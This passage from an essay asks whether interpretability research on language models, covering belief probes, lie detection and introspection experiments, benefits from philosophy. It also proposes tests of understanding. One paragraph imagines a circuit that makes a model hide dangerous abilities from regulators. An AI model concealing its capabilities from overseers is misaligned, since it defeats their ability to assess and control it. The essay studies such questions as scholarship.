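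Williams and colleagues write that this work shows what Lindsey's results do and don't establish. That slightly overstates the case, because Lindsey tested Anthropic's models, which might detect injections in another way. A 2026 study also reports some sensitivity to content, although Lederman and Mahowald think its method can't distinguish recognising a concept from being steered towards it.

### Whether interpretability needs philosophers

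Philosophers contributed experiments as well as definitions to these exchanges. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper for an online forum, Levinstein and Herrmann call themselves "philosophers, not ML people", but they trained their own probes. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, ran tens of thousands of trials. Work like this isn't open to the complaint that armchair theorising achieves nothing, which Williams and colleagues list among the objections to their view.

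The objection that interpretability researchers could do the philosophy themselves is harder to answer. Williams and colleagues reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that people who don't have to build anything are often better placed to question assumptions. That may be true, but the central distinction in the exchange about belief was also available outside philosophy. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists already separated information present in the brain from information the brain uses. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode the category of an object someone is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify it. By 2021, researchers had also found that language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their tasks don't require.

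Interpretability researchers didn't need a philosopher to distinguish information a model contains from information it uses, but Azaria and Mitchell still described what they extracted in 2023 as the model's internal belief. Two philosophers argued that information in a model isn't a belief unless the model uses it, and Marks and Tegmark then took up the point in their interventions. In the exchange about introspection, Long's proposals led directly to an experiment. These exchanges are good evidence that philosophy helped and perhaps saved time, but weaker evidence that interpretability needs it, because Williams and colleagues chose two exchanges that went well, and nobody knows how long researchers would have taken to make the same corrections alone.

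They accept that many philosophers know too little about interpretability to be useful, and that most interpretability papers still don't engage with philosophy. They propose mostly practical remedies, such as supervising students jointly and hosting philosophers in residence at laboratories.

The case for philosophy is strongest for questions that no experiment could answer. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might label "deceptive" because each makes a model withhold information. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third responds to questions about chest pain by advising emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A developer should remove the first and keep the other two, but can't learn this from the circuits' wiring. Williams and colleagues think ethics provides concepts,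 such as a person's right to know something, that a developer can use to defend the decision in public. They don't claim that ethicists have better judgement.

### What research on understanding could start from

Belief was a fairly easy concept to test because it already had rules. Nobody should believe both that the earth orbits the sun and that it doesn't, and probability theory extends this rule to uncertain beliefs. People break these rules, but Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that researchers still need some such ideal, because otherwise strange enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. Introspection already involved a contrast between what someone can learn about herself and what others can learn about her, which Binder and colleagues could test by comparing two scores.

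Understanding has no ideal as precise as probability theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Strevens's view that understanding something means grasping an accurate explanation of it, and they describe explanations as compressions that help people understand. Each definition relies on the other, so they provide a test only if someone independently defines grasping or helping. Requiring accuracy would also reject de Regt's view from the start.

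Researchers still have tests to start with. The what-if questions that exposed the loan officer's mistake about home ownership work much like the negated statements that exposed the probes. In both cases, high scores on familiar examples hid a failure on a simple variation. The condition of use applies most directly to the question of whether models understand, because each of the three tiers of understanding depends on finding a certain structure inside a model. Changing Othello-GPT's record of the board changes its moves, so the record already meets this condition.

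The introspection experiments suggest that further tests will divide understanding into more abilities instead of producing one definition. Lindsey treated noticing a thought and naming it as parts of one achievement, but the experiments showed that one could occur without the other. Similarly, a doctor might reliably sense when a diagnostic model has gone wrong without being able to say why. Researchers who had counted only complete explanations as understanding would then have to decide what to call her ability.

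Researchers could also test whether people use an explanation. They could tell one group of loan officers that a bank's network rejects applicants whose debts exceed half their income, and tell another group that the limit is two thirds. Both groups would predict the decision for an applicant with plenty of savings and debts equal to 60% of her income. Officers who use the explanation should predict a rejection in the first group and an approval in the second. If both groups give the same answers, they are probably relying on what they already thought about banks.
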